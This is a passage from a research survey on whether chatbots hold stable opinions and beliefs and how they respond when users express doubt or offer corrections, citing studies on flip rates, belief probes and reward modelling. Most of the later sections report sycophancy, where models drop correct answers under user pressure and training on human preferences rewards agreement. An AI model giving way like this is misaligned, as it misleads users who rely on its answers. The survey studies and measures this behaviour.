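A method from Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* could test more directly whether the chatbot has chosen a secret object. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, trains probes to predict a model's final multiple-choice answer while the model is still reasoning. A researcher could train a similar probe on a chatbot's internal state when it writes that it has thought of an object, to predict which object it later reveals. If the probe did no better than a guess based on how often the model names each object, the test would show no sign that the model had chosen an object for that particular game.

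### Opinions under repetition and rewording

An opinion can exist without appearing in the transcript, because training can leave a lasting tendency in the model's weights. The evidence for such tendencies is mixed. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, asked GPT-4o and several open-weight models 8,000 questions. The answers were fairly consistent across paraphrases, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions, though less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that tests of models' cultural values gave unstable results when the presentation of the questions changed.

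A replication from 2026 shows how large the effect of wording can be. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked four models about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. An earlier study had suggested that reasoning models are more willing to sacrifice the one. Himmelreich put four versions of the question to each model 100 times in March 2026. These are the shares of replies that were in favour of pulling the lever:

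| Version | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Should I pull the lever?", with the problem only named | 14% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| The same, with "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | 14% | 88% | 100% | 94% |
| With the problem described in full | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" | 99% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

A user who asked GPT-4o the fully described version would get "yes" every time they regenerated the reply, and might well conclude that the model had a firm view. Given the original version, the model refused or gave no clear answer in 69% of its replies, and the rest were split about evenly between yes and no. Regenerating a reply cannot reveal this difference because the wording of the question stays the same.

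An answer that stays the same when the question is reworded still may not be an opinion. GPT-4o-mini favoured "yes" in every version of the trolley problem, even when Himmelreich reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", so it seems to have favoured the word rather than a course of action.

GPT-4o's answers also shifted over time. On 5 March, 30.3% of 1,000 replies to the original question were in favour, but on 14 March, 14% of 100 were. The model version and prompt were the same, and the rate was steady within each session. The gap is too large for chance to explain. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters or serving software, but did not record the code OpenAI returns to identify the server configuration.

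The context can also supply an opinion outright. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) had GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions in the role of real participants in the European Social Survey. Each prompt listed 31 facts about the person, such as age, country, income and personal values. For 1,000 of these people, they asked every question three times in separate requests. Two answers to the same prompt matched 70.5% of the time, and all three matched 57.9% of the time.

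They also calculated reliability, the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between the people described:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between people}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between people}} + \sigma^2_{\text{between draws}}}$$

Reliability averaged 0.825 over the 15 questions. High agreement does not always mean high reliability. On interest in politics, two answers matched 92.1% of the time but reliability was only 0.645, because GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" for nearly nine in ten people and so barely distinguished between them. On personal responsibility for climate change, only 62.2% of pairs matched but reliability was 0.947. Agreement was lower because neighbouring points on a long scale counted as different answers, and reliability was high because the differences between people were large.

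These steady answers follow from the descriptions in the prompts, so they do not show what GPT-5-mini would answer without a description. Drawing more answers for one simulated person is also not equivalent to simulating several people. The variation between draws was only 12% as large as the variation among real people that the 31 facts did not explain.

### What stays the same when the role changes

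The weakest part of the twenty-questions argument is its analogy between a secret object and a character. Shanahan and colleagues apply it to base models, which are trained only to predict text. They say it is unclear how far their account holds after further training, which is designed to make one helpful character much more likely than the others.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether playing a role changes a model's internal representation of facts. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures, such as Darwin, who would have accepted claims now known to be false, for example that a substance called the aether carries light. A probe scored how strongly the model's internal values marked each claim as true, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

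Training the model on 300 answers in character made it identify itself as the figure 98.4% of the time, but moved the probe's score for the figure's false beliefs by only 0.05. A more thorough form of character training moved the score by 0.124. The largest shift, 0.28, came from training that makes a model broadly harmful, and was on false claims about historical atrocities. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track something related to truth rather than truth itself, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

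If the probe does track truth, a chatbot can change character while most of what it represents as fact stays the same, which limits how far the object analogy applies. The experiment had no comparable probe for opinions or preferences, which may depend much more on the role.

### The same dispute about people

Political scientists have long argued over people's unstable answers. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) examined interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many changed sides with no clear pattern. Converse concluded that on some issues only a minority had an opinion and the others answered as if tossing a coin. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes.

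Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed the instability to the questions instead. People with stable opinions will answer a vague question inconsistently, and after correcting for this error he found that the underlying opinions were much more stable. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, dropped the assumption that people have either one fixed opinion or none. In their model, as Suchecki and Florès summarise it, people answer by averaging over the considerations they sample at that moment. For example, if someone cares about both poverty and high taxes, their answer about welfare depends on which comes to mind.

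A few interviews may not be enough to tell these explanations apart. Suppose that in one population 40% of people have a fixed opinion on a yes/no question and 60% toss a coin. In another, everyone has a fixed opinion but gives the wrong answer by mistake 18.4% of the time. These are the shares of people who would give the same answer every time:

| Population | 2 interviews | 3 interviews | 10 interviews |
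|---|---|---|---|
| 40% fixed opinions, 60% coin tosses | 70% | 55% | 40% |
| All fixed opinions, with random mistakes | 70% | 55% | 13% |

A researcher can ask a chatbot a thousand opinion questions ten times each, starting from the same context every time, and compare the results with both patterns. This wouldn't work with a person, who would remember the questions from earlier interviews.

Redrawing answers does not show why the wording matters, and Himmelreich's results fit more than one explanation. GPT-4o's answers on the trolley problem seem to fit Achen's account. Asking for advice seems to trigger refusals, and the answers agree when the wording avoids this. In a second dilemma, someone must push a person off a footbridge to stop the tram. The reasoning model o3 favoured pushing in 43% of replies when the prompt described the case and in 9% when it asked whether pushing was permissible.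 Because these answers do not settle on one value, they fit Zaller and Feldman's account better. Himmelreich writes that the data cannot show whether the model has a stable disposition or constructs its answers in context.

### Conditions for calling it a belief

*Still no lie detector for LLMs* describes reading a model's beliefs directly from its internal state as a kind of mind-reading. Any such attempt needs a standard for what would count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for an internal representation:

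- Accuracy: it is generally right about matters on which one would expect the model to have beliefs.
- Coherence: it fits together logically, so that a claim and its denial are not both probable.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it when it produces its replies.

Variation across draws has little effect on accuracy and uniformity, since both concern the representation rather than a single reply. Accuracy also barely applies to a preference or a secret object, because there is no outside fact to check the answer against.

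A chatbot can answer "yes" in one draw and "no" in the next and still be coherent, because belief can come in degrees. If a model gives a claim a probability of 70% and its denial 30%, those probabilities are coherent, even though its draws will often disagree. A model is incoherent when its probabilities do not fit together, for example when one of ten numbers must be right but its "yes" probabilities for them add up to almost zero. Rewording a question can also reveal incoherence, provided that both versions ask the same thing. GPT-4o-mini favoured pushing the person off the footbridge in at most 7% of replies to "Should I?" and in 92% to "Is it morally permissible?", but someone can consistently hold that an act is permissible and still advise against it.

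Variation across draws most directly threatens the condition of use, which requires a model to use its internal representation when it produces a reply. If a model's internal values clearly favour one answer but its replies vary, something other than that representation must be shaping them, as with facts that a model stores but seldom states. Role-play is a milder case. A model playing Darwin may affirm the aether while the probe marks the claim as false, much as an actor says lines without believing them, so a fair test of use would also look at replies outside the role. Anthropic's experiments address this condition most directly because they intervene on the model's internal patterns. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the patterns they call its J-space, it still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it lost the more complex abilities that depended on them.

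## What happens when the user only expresses doubt

A user who challenges an answer with "Are you sure?" offers no argument or alternative answer. To tell whether the challenge caused the answer to change, a researcher needs to know how often it would have changed anyway.

### The resampling baseline

If p_a is the probability of answer a, two independent draws give different answers with probability

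$$1 - \sum_a p_a^2$$

This is the resampling baseline for the question, and it is 46% for the earlier example with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the answer in that example changed in 50% of conversations after "Are you sure?", the challenge would have added only 4 percentage points.

A flip, or change of answer, is harmful if a right answer becomes wrong and helpful if a wrong answer becomes right. Many studies report the share of right answers that become wrong, but a redraw alone can also make this share large. If the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a test's questions, a redraw turns a third of the right answers into wrong ones.

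However, regenerating answers corrects as many wrong ones as it spoils right ones on average, which is why total scores stay steady from run to run. A large imbalance between the two kinds of change is therefore evidence that the user's message had an effect, even if nobody measured how often answers change without it. Similar counts don't rule out an effect, because the message could cause both kinds of change equally often.

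A redraw is also an imperfect comparison, because a challenged model can see its first answer and may tend to repeat it. A better control keeps the first answer in the context and adds a neutral message. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compares the neutral "Please give your final answer" with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right."

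They also point out that a flip rate depends both on how strongly a message affects the model and on how strongly the model favored its first answer. They measure the latter by the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers. Suppose a message lowers the log-odds of the first answer by 1 on two questions, each with two possible answers. An answer with a probability of 0.9 falls to 0.77 and remains the likelier one. An answer with a probability of 0.6 falls to 0.36, so greedy decoding now gives the other. A model that flips less often than another may therefore be just as easily influenced but have given its first answers higher probabilities.

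### Early experiments

Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, ran 67,640 short conversations with ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each model answered a classification question and then received one of five challenges. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. All the models used greedy decoding, so random sampling can explain little of this, but the experiment had no neutral follow-up message for comparison.

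Models changed 27% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 57% when told "I don't think so, are you sure?" Apologies were a poor guide to whether an answer had changed. Claude 2 apologised in 14% of conversations and changed its answer in 57%, while Cohere's Command-XL apologised in 43% and changed its answer in 15%.

Researchers at the time also hoped that a model could find its own mistakes if asked to look again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having models answer a question, review the answer and answer again. Accuracy fell in nearly every test. GPT-4 went from 95.5% to 91.5% on school maths problems after one review, and GPT-3.5 went from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in the multiple-choice test often looked relevant,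 so a request to find problems pushed the model towards one of them.

Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction because they used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. With that rule, GPT-3.5's score rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on the maths problems. But the rule keeps every correction and never lets the model replace a right answer with a wrong one, so even simply regenerating the answers would raise the score. The score then measures something close to pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. A user without the answer key can't apply the rule.

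### Four models and 200 problems

Saadat and Nemzer repeated the experiment with newer models in *Certainty robustness* (February 2026). They took 200 maths and reasoning problems from LiveBench, a test designed to avoid questions that models have seen in training. Each model answered every problem once. The researchers then continued from that answer in separate conversations, replying "Are you sure?" in one and "You are wrong!" in another.

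| Model | Challenge | Correct before | Correct after | Harmful flips | Helpful flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Are you sure? | 133 | 67 | 72 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | You are wrong! | 133 | 114 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Are you sure? | 131 | 132 | 9 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | You are wrong! | 131 | 49 | 93 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Are you sure? | 169 | 174 | 2 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | You are wrong! | 169 | 166 | 14 | 11 |
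| Llama 4 Scout | Are you sure? | 73 | 79 | 6 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Scout | You are wrong! | 73 | 77 | 14 | 18 |

The study did not measure how often the answers would have changed without a challenge, but comparing the numbers of harmful and helpful flips gives some idea. Redraws cannot plausibly explain the results for GPT-5.2 after "Are you sure?" or for Claude Sonnet 4.5 after "You are wrong!" Even if all the problems had been equally hard for GPT-5.2, redraws would have produced about 45 flips of each kind on average, but it made 72 harmful flips and 6 helpful ones. Chance would produce a split as uneven as Claude Sonnet 4.5's 30 to 11 only about once in 200 tries.

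The other five rows could all come from redraws. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 9 harmful and 10 helpful flips after "Are you sure?", as one would expect if the question had no effect. Gemini 3 Pro's rise from 169 to 174 correct answers could also be chance rather than self-correction. It made seven helpful flips and two harmful ones, and nine coin tosses split at least that unevenly 18% of the time. Saadat and Nemzer describe this result as "well-calibrated certainty", but nine flips are too few to support that description.

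Oddly, GPT-5.2 lost far more right answers after a mild question than after a flat contradiction. Saadat and Nemzer infer that the two messages trigger different behaviors learned in training. The grading may also have contributed to the difference. In the 2023 experiment, Laban and colleagues could extract a final answer from only 82% of replies to a challenge, and they added a third turn to ask for it. Saadat and Nemzer mention no such step, so some of the 72 harmful flips may be replies that discussed the problem without restating the answer.

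The paper also gives each model a robustness score, with two points for each problem answered correctly both times and one point for each problem answered correctly once. The total is the number of correct first answers plus the number of correct second answers. The score can't show how stable a model is, because a harmful flip and a helpful flip each earn one point. If two models have the same number of correct first answers, one that never changes an answer gets the same score as one that makes 50 harmful and 50 helpful flips.

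In a third set of conversations, the models stated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 100. They gained that many points if the answer was right and lost that many if it was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro did best with 13,795 points, which the paper treats as a sign of good calibration. But a model that gave the same answers and claimed 100% confidence every time would have scored 13,800, so Gemini's score is no evidence that it was less confident when it was wrong. GPT-5.2 scored 8,543, well above the 6,600 it would have scored by always claiming 100% confidence, so it must have stated lower confidence on at least some of its wrong answers. It still gave up more than half of its right answers when asked whether it was sure.

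The results have other limits. The study used only 200 problems and one first answer to each, so the results do not show whether a model would give a right answer every time or only half the time. The researchers do not report the temperature or how much reasoning the models did. Both work at TELUS Digital, which sells AI services, although they have published their data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which may respond quite differently.

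### Doubt repeated over many turns

A user may express doubt more than once. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, sent "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" nine times in a row after each first answer. They ran most of the tests on two small models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-nano, at temperature 0. These are the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on about 3,000 multiple-choice maths problems:

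| Repeated message | Accuracy of first answers | Lowest accuracy in later turns | Predicted long-run accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think again | 40.7% | 30.1% | about 31% |
| Are you sure? | 41.4% | 36.4% | 25.8% |
| You are wrong | 41.0% | 29.1% | about 30% |

The predictions in the last column come from a two-state Markov chain. This is a model in which an answer is either right or wrong, and the chance of moving between the two states depends only on the current state, not on anything earlier in the conversation. Let h be the chance that a right answer is wrong after the next message, and g the chance that a wrong answer is right. If a share a_i of the answers is right at turn i, the share at the next turn is

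$$a_{i+1} = (1 - h)\,a_i + g\,(1 - a_i)$$

The first term counts the right answers that survive, and the second counts the wrong answers that the model corrects. Accuracy stops changing when harmful and helpful flips cancel out, so that ha = g(1 − a). Solving for a gives the long-run accuracy:

$$a_\infty = \frac{g}{g + h}$$

He et al. estimated h and g from 80% of the questions and used them to predict accuracy on the rest. With the prompt "Think again", the predicted accuracy of the tenth answer was within 0.4 percentage points of the actual accuracy for GPT-4.1-nano and within 3.8 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

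The long-run figure can differ greatly from what a user would see. "Are you sure?" caused the smallest observed fall in the table but the largest predicted one. When flips are rare, the chain moves slowly, and after ten turns it may have moved only a small part of the way to its final value.

Accuracy can also rise without a model finding its mistakes. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy started at about 10% and rose by roughly 2 percentage points over the turns. He et al. suggest that when so few of a model's answers are right, switching at random will rarely replace a correct answer and will sometimes land on one.

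As a control, they also repeated each of 500 maths problems nine times to Gemini 1.5 Flash without expressing doubt. Accuracy varied by 0.2 to 2.8 points between turns. This supports their view that the follow-up messages caused most of the larger losses. The evidence is weaker for "Are you sure?", after which accuracy fell by at most 5 points over nine turns.

The control reports only total accuracy, which can hide many individual flips that cancel out. It therefore shows that repetition did not push accuracy in one direction, but not how often individual answers changed. That rate is needed to judge whether a single flip came from the doubt.

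The same formula can extend the results of Saadat and Nemzer, who challenged each answer only once. After "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 lost 72 of 133 right answers, so h is 0.54, and it corrected 6 of 67 wrong ones, so g is 0.09. Its long-run accuracy would be 0.09/0.63, or about 14%. The other values follow in the same way:

| Model | First answers | Long run, "Are you sure?" | Long run, "You are wrong!" |
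|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5% | 14% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.5% | 68% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.5% | 95% | 81% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 36.5% | 53% | 42% |

These long-run figures are extrapolated from a single challenge, and nobody has measured them. Small changes in the flip counts would shift them. If Gemini 3 Pro had made three harmful and six helpful flips instead of two and seven, its figure would be 92% instead of 95%. Llama 4 Scout's predicted rise to 53% rests on 12 helpful flips against 6 harmful ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

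The chain also gives every right answer the same chance of changing. Right answers that survive one "Are you sure?" are probably more likely to survive the next, so GPT-5.2 would probably stay above 14%. Similarly, the problems that Gemini 3 Pro still got wrong after one challenge are probably the hardest for it, so it may never reach 95%.

### How training can reward giving way

If models learn to give way during training, earlier versions of the same model should give way less. Yao and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on 13 versions of open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ranging from base models to finished chat models. They read the probabilities of the answer letters directly, so their results do not depend on sampling. They also compared questions on which each model had been similarly sure of its answer.

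The base models largely kept their answers when the user only objected. Every version with further training gave up right answers more often than its base model, at every level of certainty. Base models already leaned towards an answer that the prompt attributed to someone, so that kind of deference seems to come from pretraining, while giving in to a bare objection seems to come from later training.

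Other studies disagree about when this behavior appears. Yao and colleagues cite one in which base models with 3 to 4 billion weights abandoned their answers about half the time when challenged without any supporting argument, and they attribute part of the disagreement to differences in method. A base model has not learned to take turns in a conversation, so its reply to an objection may depend heavily on how the researcher lays out the text.

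Human preferences are one likely reason chatbots give in when a user expresses doubt. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first showed how readily five assistants gave way when told "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. The researchers then examined 15,000 pairs of replies from data that Anthropic published, in which people had marked the reply they preferred. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices.

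Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply people chose. The effect was small, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies. When Sharma and colleagues selected replies more strongly with a model trained on such preferences, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

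Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human preferences makes a model give way more often. In this kind of training, a reward model learns to predict which replies people prefer, and the developer adjusts the chatbot towards replies with a high predicted reward r. If the training works perfectly, the new probability of each reply is its old probability multiplied by e^{βr} and rescaled. The number β is larger when the training pursues reward more strongly and matters less how far the chatbot moves from its starting point. It follows that

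$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{average of } e^{\beta r} \text{ over replies that give way}}{\text{average of } e^{\beta r} \text{ over replies that hold firm}}$$

Here the odds are the probability that the model gives way divided by the probability that it holds firm. Suppose it gives way 30% of the time before training, and replies in which it gives way receive one more unit of reward than the others. With β = 1, the odds grow by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, so the model gives way 54% of the time after training. With β = 2, the figure is 76%. If the model gave way only 1% of the time before training, the same difference in reward would raise this to 2.7% with β = 1 and 6.9% with β = 2. A small bias in the reward therefore has the largest effect where the model was already undecided.

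By the same formula, training makes a model more likely to keep its answer when doing so earns the higher reward. To measure which case is more common, Shapira and colleagues took many prompts and generated 64 replies to each that endorsed a user's error and 64 that corrected it. They then scored the replies with public reward models. The endorsing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. This share was slightly larger when the user had challenged a first answer than when the user had suggested an answer at the start.

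On most prompts, then, these reward models scored the correct reply higher than the one that agreed with the user. To test whether this difference in scores predicts behaviour, the researchers had a reward model choose the best of several replies. Giving it more replies to choose from led to more agreement on prompts where it scored agreement higher, and to less on the others. The language model wrote the scored replies under instructions to agree or to correct, so the difference in scores may be larger or smaller for replies it writes without those instructions.

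Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias comes from having people rate replies to their own questions. Someone who wrongly doubts a right answer will tend to prefer a reply that abandons it. A separate rater would be less likely to share the mistake.

Models may also be sycophantic in more than one way. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) compared three proposed types of sycophancy across 948 situations. A classifier that saw only the text identified the type 57.8% of the time, but the models' internal activations separated the three types perfectly from the 14th layer onward. Two replies that abandon a right answer may therefore come from different processes, and a training method that reduces one may not reduce another.

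### Whether doubt is evidence

A person who hears "Are you sure?" has some reason to check, because people tend to question answers that look wrong. A model that lowers its confidence may likewise be making a reasonable inference. Sharma and colleagues themselves write that when a model should defer is "a nuanced question", and Batzner, Stocker and colleagues warn in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) that sycophancy is hard to distinguish from related behaviour.

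Bayes' rule shows how much a user's doubt should lower a model's confidence in its answer. Suppose a model gives its answer a 90% chance of being right, and users question wrong answers three times as often as right ones. The doubt then reduces the odds that the answer is right from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, or 75%. The model should be less confident but keep the answer, because it is still the most likely one. If the first answer had a probability of 50% and another had 40%, the same doubt would reduce the first to 25% and raise the other to 60%, so the model should switch.

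In the experiments, the researchers challenged every answer, right or wrong, so the doubt gave no information about which answers were wrong. It could lower accuracy, but could raise it only by luck. The models had no way to detect that every answer was being challenged. A model could therefore do badly in such a test and still be useful to people who mostly question wrong answers.

The flip counts show how well users would have to spot errors for this defence to work. GPT-5.2 lost 72 right answers and corrected 6 wrong ones after "Are you sure?", so users would have to question its wrong answers at least 12 times as often as its right ones for the challenge to do no harm overall. The ratio is about 8.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 after "You are wrong!" and 2.7 for GPT-5.2 after the same message. An expert who checks the work might reach the higher ratios, but someone who asks because they don't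 know the answer probably won't. Even an expert's doubt would justify a switch only if the model had a better answer, and GPT-5.2 found the right one for only 9% of its errors.

In the 2023 experiment, expressing doubt led all ten models to change wrong answers more often than right ones. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, and about 88% of its first answers were right. Based on these averages, a first answer that GPT-4 changed had roughly a 28% chance of being wrong, compared with 12% for its first answers in general. An answer that it kept still had about a 9% chance of being wrong. A user could therefore learn a little about the first answer by asking "Are you sure?", but most of the answers that GPT-4 changed had been right.

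### Training remedies

One remedy is to train a model on examples of the desired behaviour. Laban and colleagues fine-tuned an open-weight model, Mistral-7B, on artificial conversations that contained challenges, which reduced the loss of accuracy by 60%.

Developers can also change the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for replies that endorse a user's error, just large enough to stop training from making such replies more common. In the example above, where giving way earns one extra unit of reward, the penalty is one unit, and the model gives way 30% of the time both before and after training. They prove that this changes the result of ordinary training as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose among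 several replies.

The penalty only prevents an increase, so a model that already gave way 30% of the time would keep doing so. It also requires software that can reliably detect agreement with an error during training. If that software makes mistakes, training may produce replies that it misses, such as ones that give way without saying so openly. If the penalty also applied to replies that rightly accept a user's doubt, the model would learn to defend its errors. A test of any remedy therefore needs to count helpful flips as well as harmful ones.

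Companies report progress using their own methods. Anthropic writes in its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 that sycophancy is "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. That assessment covers sycophancy in general, including flattery and agreement with opinions, so it does not establish how often the model drops a right answer when a user asks whether it is sure.

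## What happens when the user supplies a correction

A user who writes "No, it was 1932" gives a chatbot more information than one who only asks whether it is sure. A good model would accept right corrections and reject wrong ones, so a test has to measure both how often the model accepts wrong corrections and how often it rejects right ones. Neither rate means much alone, because a model could get the first to zero by never changing an answer and the second to zero by accepting every correction.

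### How much a correction should count

Bayes' rule gives a standard for when to switch. Let A be the model's answer and B the user's. Once the user has named B, the odds between the two answers are

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{user names } B)}{P(B \mid \text{user names } B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{user names } B \mid A \text{ is right})}{P(\text{user names } B \mid B \text{ is right})}$$

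Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.1, with the remaining 0.1 spread over other answers. The user names B with probability 0.7 when B is right and 0.1 when A is right. After the user names B, the odds of A to B are 0.8 × 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.7, or 8 to 7, so A is still slightly more likely. If a better-informed user names B with probability 0.9 when B is right and only 0.03 when A is right, the odds are 24 to 90 and the model should switch to B, even if both users typed the same words.

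With these starting probabilities, a switch makes sense only if the user is more than eight times as likely to name B when B is right as when A is right. The ratio is 7 for the first user and 30 for the second. A chatbot rarely has such figures, but the subject helps it estimate them. For example, people are almost always right about their own birthdays but much less often about a medieval king's. An argument is further evidence because the model can check the steps, and a sound proof of B should be enough to justify switching, regardless of who wrote it.

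Even an ideal reasoner would accept some wrong corrections, because reliable users are sometimes wrong. But it would respond differently to good and bad evidence, and an experiment can test whether a model does the same.

### Arguments for a wrong answer

In *Who Flips?* (June 2026), Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues measured how often an argument for a wrong answer makes a model abandon a right one. They first gave a model a multiple-choice question and one of the wrong options, and told it to defend that option in one, three, five or ten sentences without hedging. The model could refuse. The same model then answered the question in a fresh session. If it was right, the researchers showed it the argument and asked again for the correct answer. They named no source for the argument and expressed no disagreement of their own, in order to separate the effect of the reasoning from the pressure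 of a user who objects.

The test ran seven models at temperature 0 on 2,052 questions from the 57 subjects of MMLU, a benchmark of general and academic knowledge. A second version of the challenge added a note attributing the argument to the model itself in an earlier session. The table gives the share of right answers that became wrong, averaged over the four lengths of argument.

| Model | Anonymous argument | Argument attributed to the model itself |
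|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

When users supplied a correction, Llama-3.1-8B changed almost every correct answer. Within the Qwen family, larger models kept their correct answers more often, but Llama-3.3-70B changed its correct answers almost twice as often as Qwen3.5-9B, which has about an eighth as many weights.

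Longer arguments made little difference on average. The mean flip rate was 48.4% with one sentence and 50.2% with ten. The two smaller Qwen models flipped about 10 points more often with the longest arguments, while the three steadiest models flipped slightly less often, by amounts that could be chance. When the researchers showed models each other's ten-sentence arguments, which model was challenged accounted for 76.7% of the variation in flip rates, and which model wrote the argument accounted for 12.0%.

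Attributing the argument to the model raised the flip rate for all seven models, by 7.1 percentage points on average. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that models tend to defer to their own earlier output. Part of the rise may also be reasonable. If a model really had answered the same question differently in another session, its answers would be inconsistent, which is a reason to trust each one less. But the note was misleading because it left out that the researchers had told the model which option to defend.

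Averaged over the models, flip rates ranged by subject from 20.9% in elementary mathematics to 80.8% in moral disputes. Redoing a calculation can show that an argument about mathematics is wrong, but ethical questions have no such check, and the answer key itself may be open to dispute.

Some of the flips may have had little to do with the arguments. The researchers did not try a neutral second message, and their question, "Given this new reasoning, what is then the correct answer?", could suggest that the answer ought to change. These two points can't explain a gap of 80 percentage points between models that received the same wording, but they make the lowest rates harder to interpret. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning modes, although the prompt let them think in the visible reply, so chatbots that reason by default may behave differently.

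Nikeghbal and colleagues also built a harder test using only the argument that had flipped the most models on each question. The average flip rate rose from 50.2% to 61.5%, and Qwen3.5-9B's rose from 45.8% to 69.4%. Part of this increase comes from selecting arguments that had already worked best on the same seven models.

The main limitation of the experiment is that every correction was wrong. The 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B could mean that the model evaluates arguments well or that it tends to resist corrections, right or wrong. Only a test that includes correct corrections could distinguish the two.

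### The same argument in a conversation and in a comparison

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) measured both error rates. They asked eight models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, multiple-choice questions and collected cases in which two models disagreed. They then used one model's reasoning as the correction for the other. The first answer was right and the correction wrong in about half of the cases, and the reverse was true in the rest.

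The researchers presented each correction in several forms. In one, the user sent the other model's full reasoning and asked for a final choice. In another, the researchers put both answers side by side in a single prompt and asked which was more accurate. Shorter versions gave only the other answer, either for the model to assess or as an ordinary remark from a user. The next table shows the results averaged over the eight models.

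| Form of the correction | Wrong corrections accepted | Right corrections rejected | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side | 31% | 44% | 36% |
| Full reasoning from the user | 45% | 34% | 41% |
| Bare answer, with a request to assess it | 16% | 68% | 34% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43% | 35% | 40% |
| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 7% | 45% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. If a share s of the corrections are right, and the model accepts right corrections at a rate R and wrong ones at a rate W, corrections improve accuracy on balance when sR is greater than (1 − s)W. The break-even value of s is therefore W/(R + W). In the last row it is 0.76/(0.93 + 0.76), or 45%, so users who state the answer flatly help the model only if more than 45% of their answers are right.

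Seven of the eight models accepted the full argument more often from a user than in the comparison, although the difference was not always statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini accepted it less often from a user. Kim and Khashabi conclude that the conversation makes models more sycophantic. They advise users who want to correct a chatbot to open a new session and ask it to compare the two answers.

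Following that advice helps less than it sounds, because the models also rejected more right corrections in the comparison. If the first answers were right half the time, accuracy on the disputed questions would rise from 50% to about 62% with the comparison and 61% with the user's argument. The paper describes the comparison as a net accuracy gain of 24.6%, but that figure is the difference between the two acceptance rates, R − W, which is twice the accuracy gain when half the first answers are right.

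Full reasoning was more persuasive than half of it, and half was more persuasive than a bare answer offered for assessment. *Who Flips?* found that length had only a small effect, possibly because even its shortest argument contained one sentence of reasoning. Giving any reason at all may matter more than expanding the argument from one sentence to ten.

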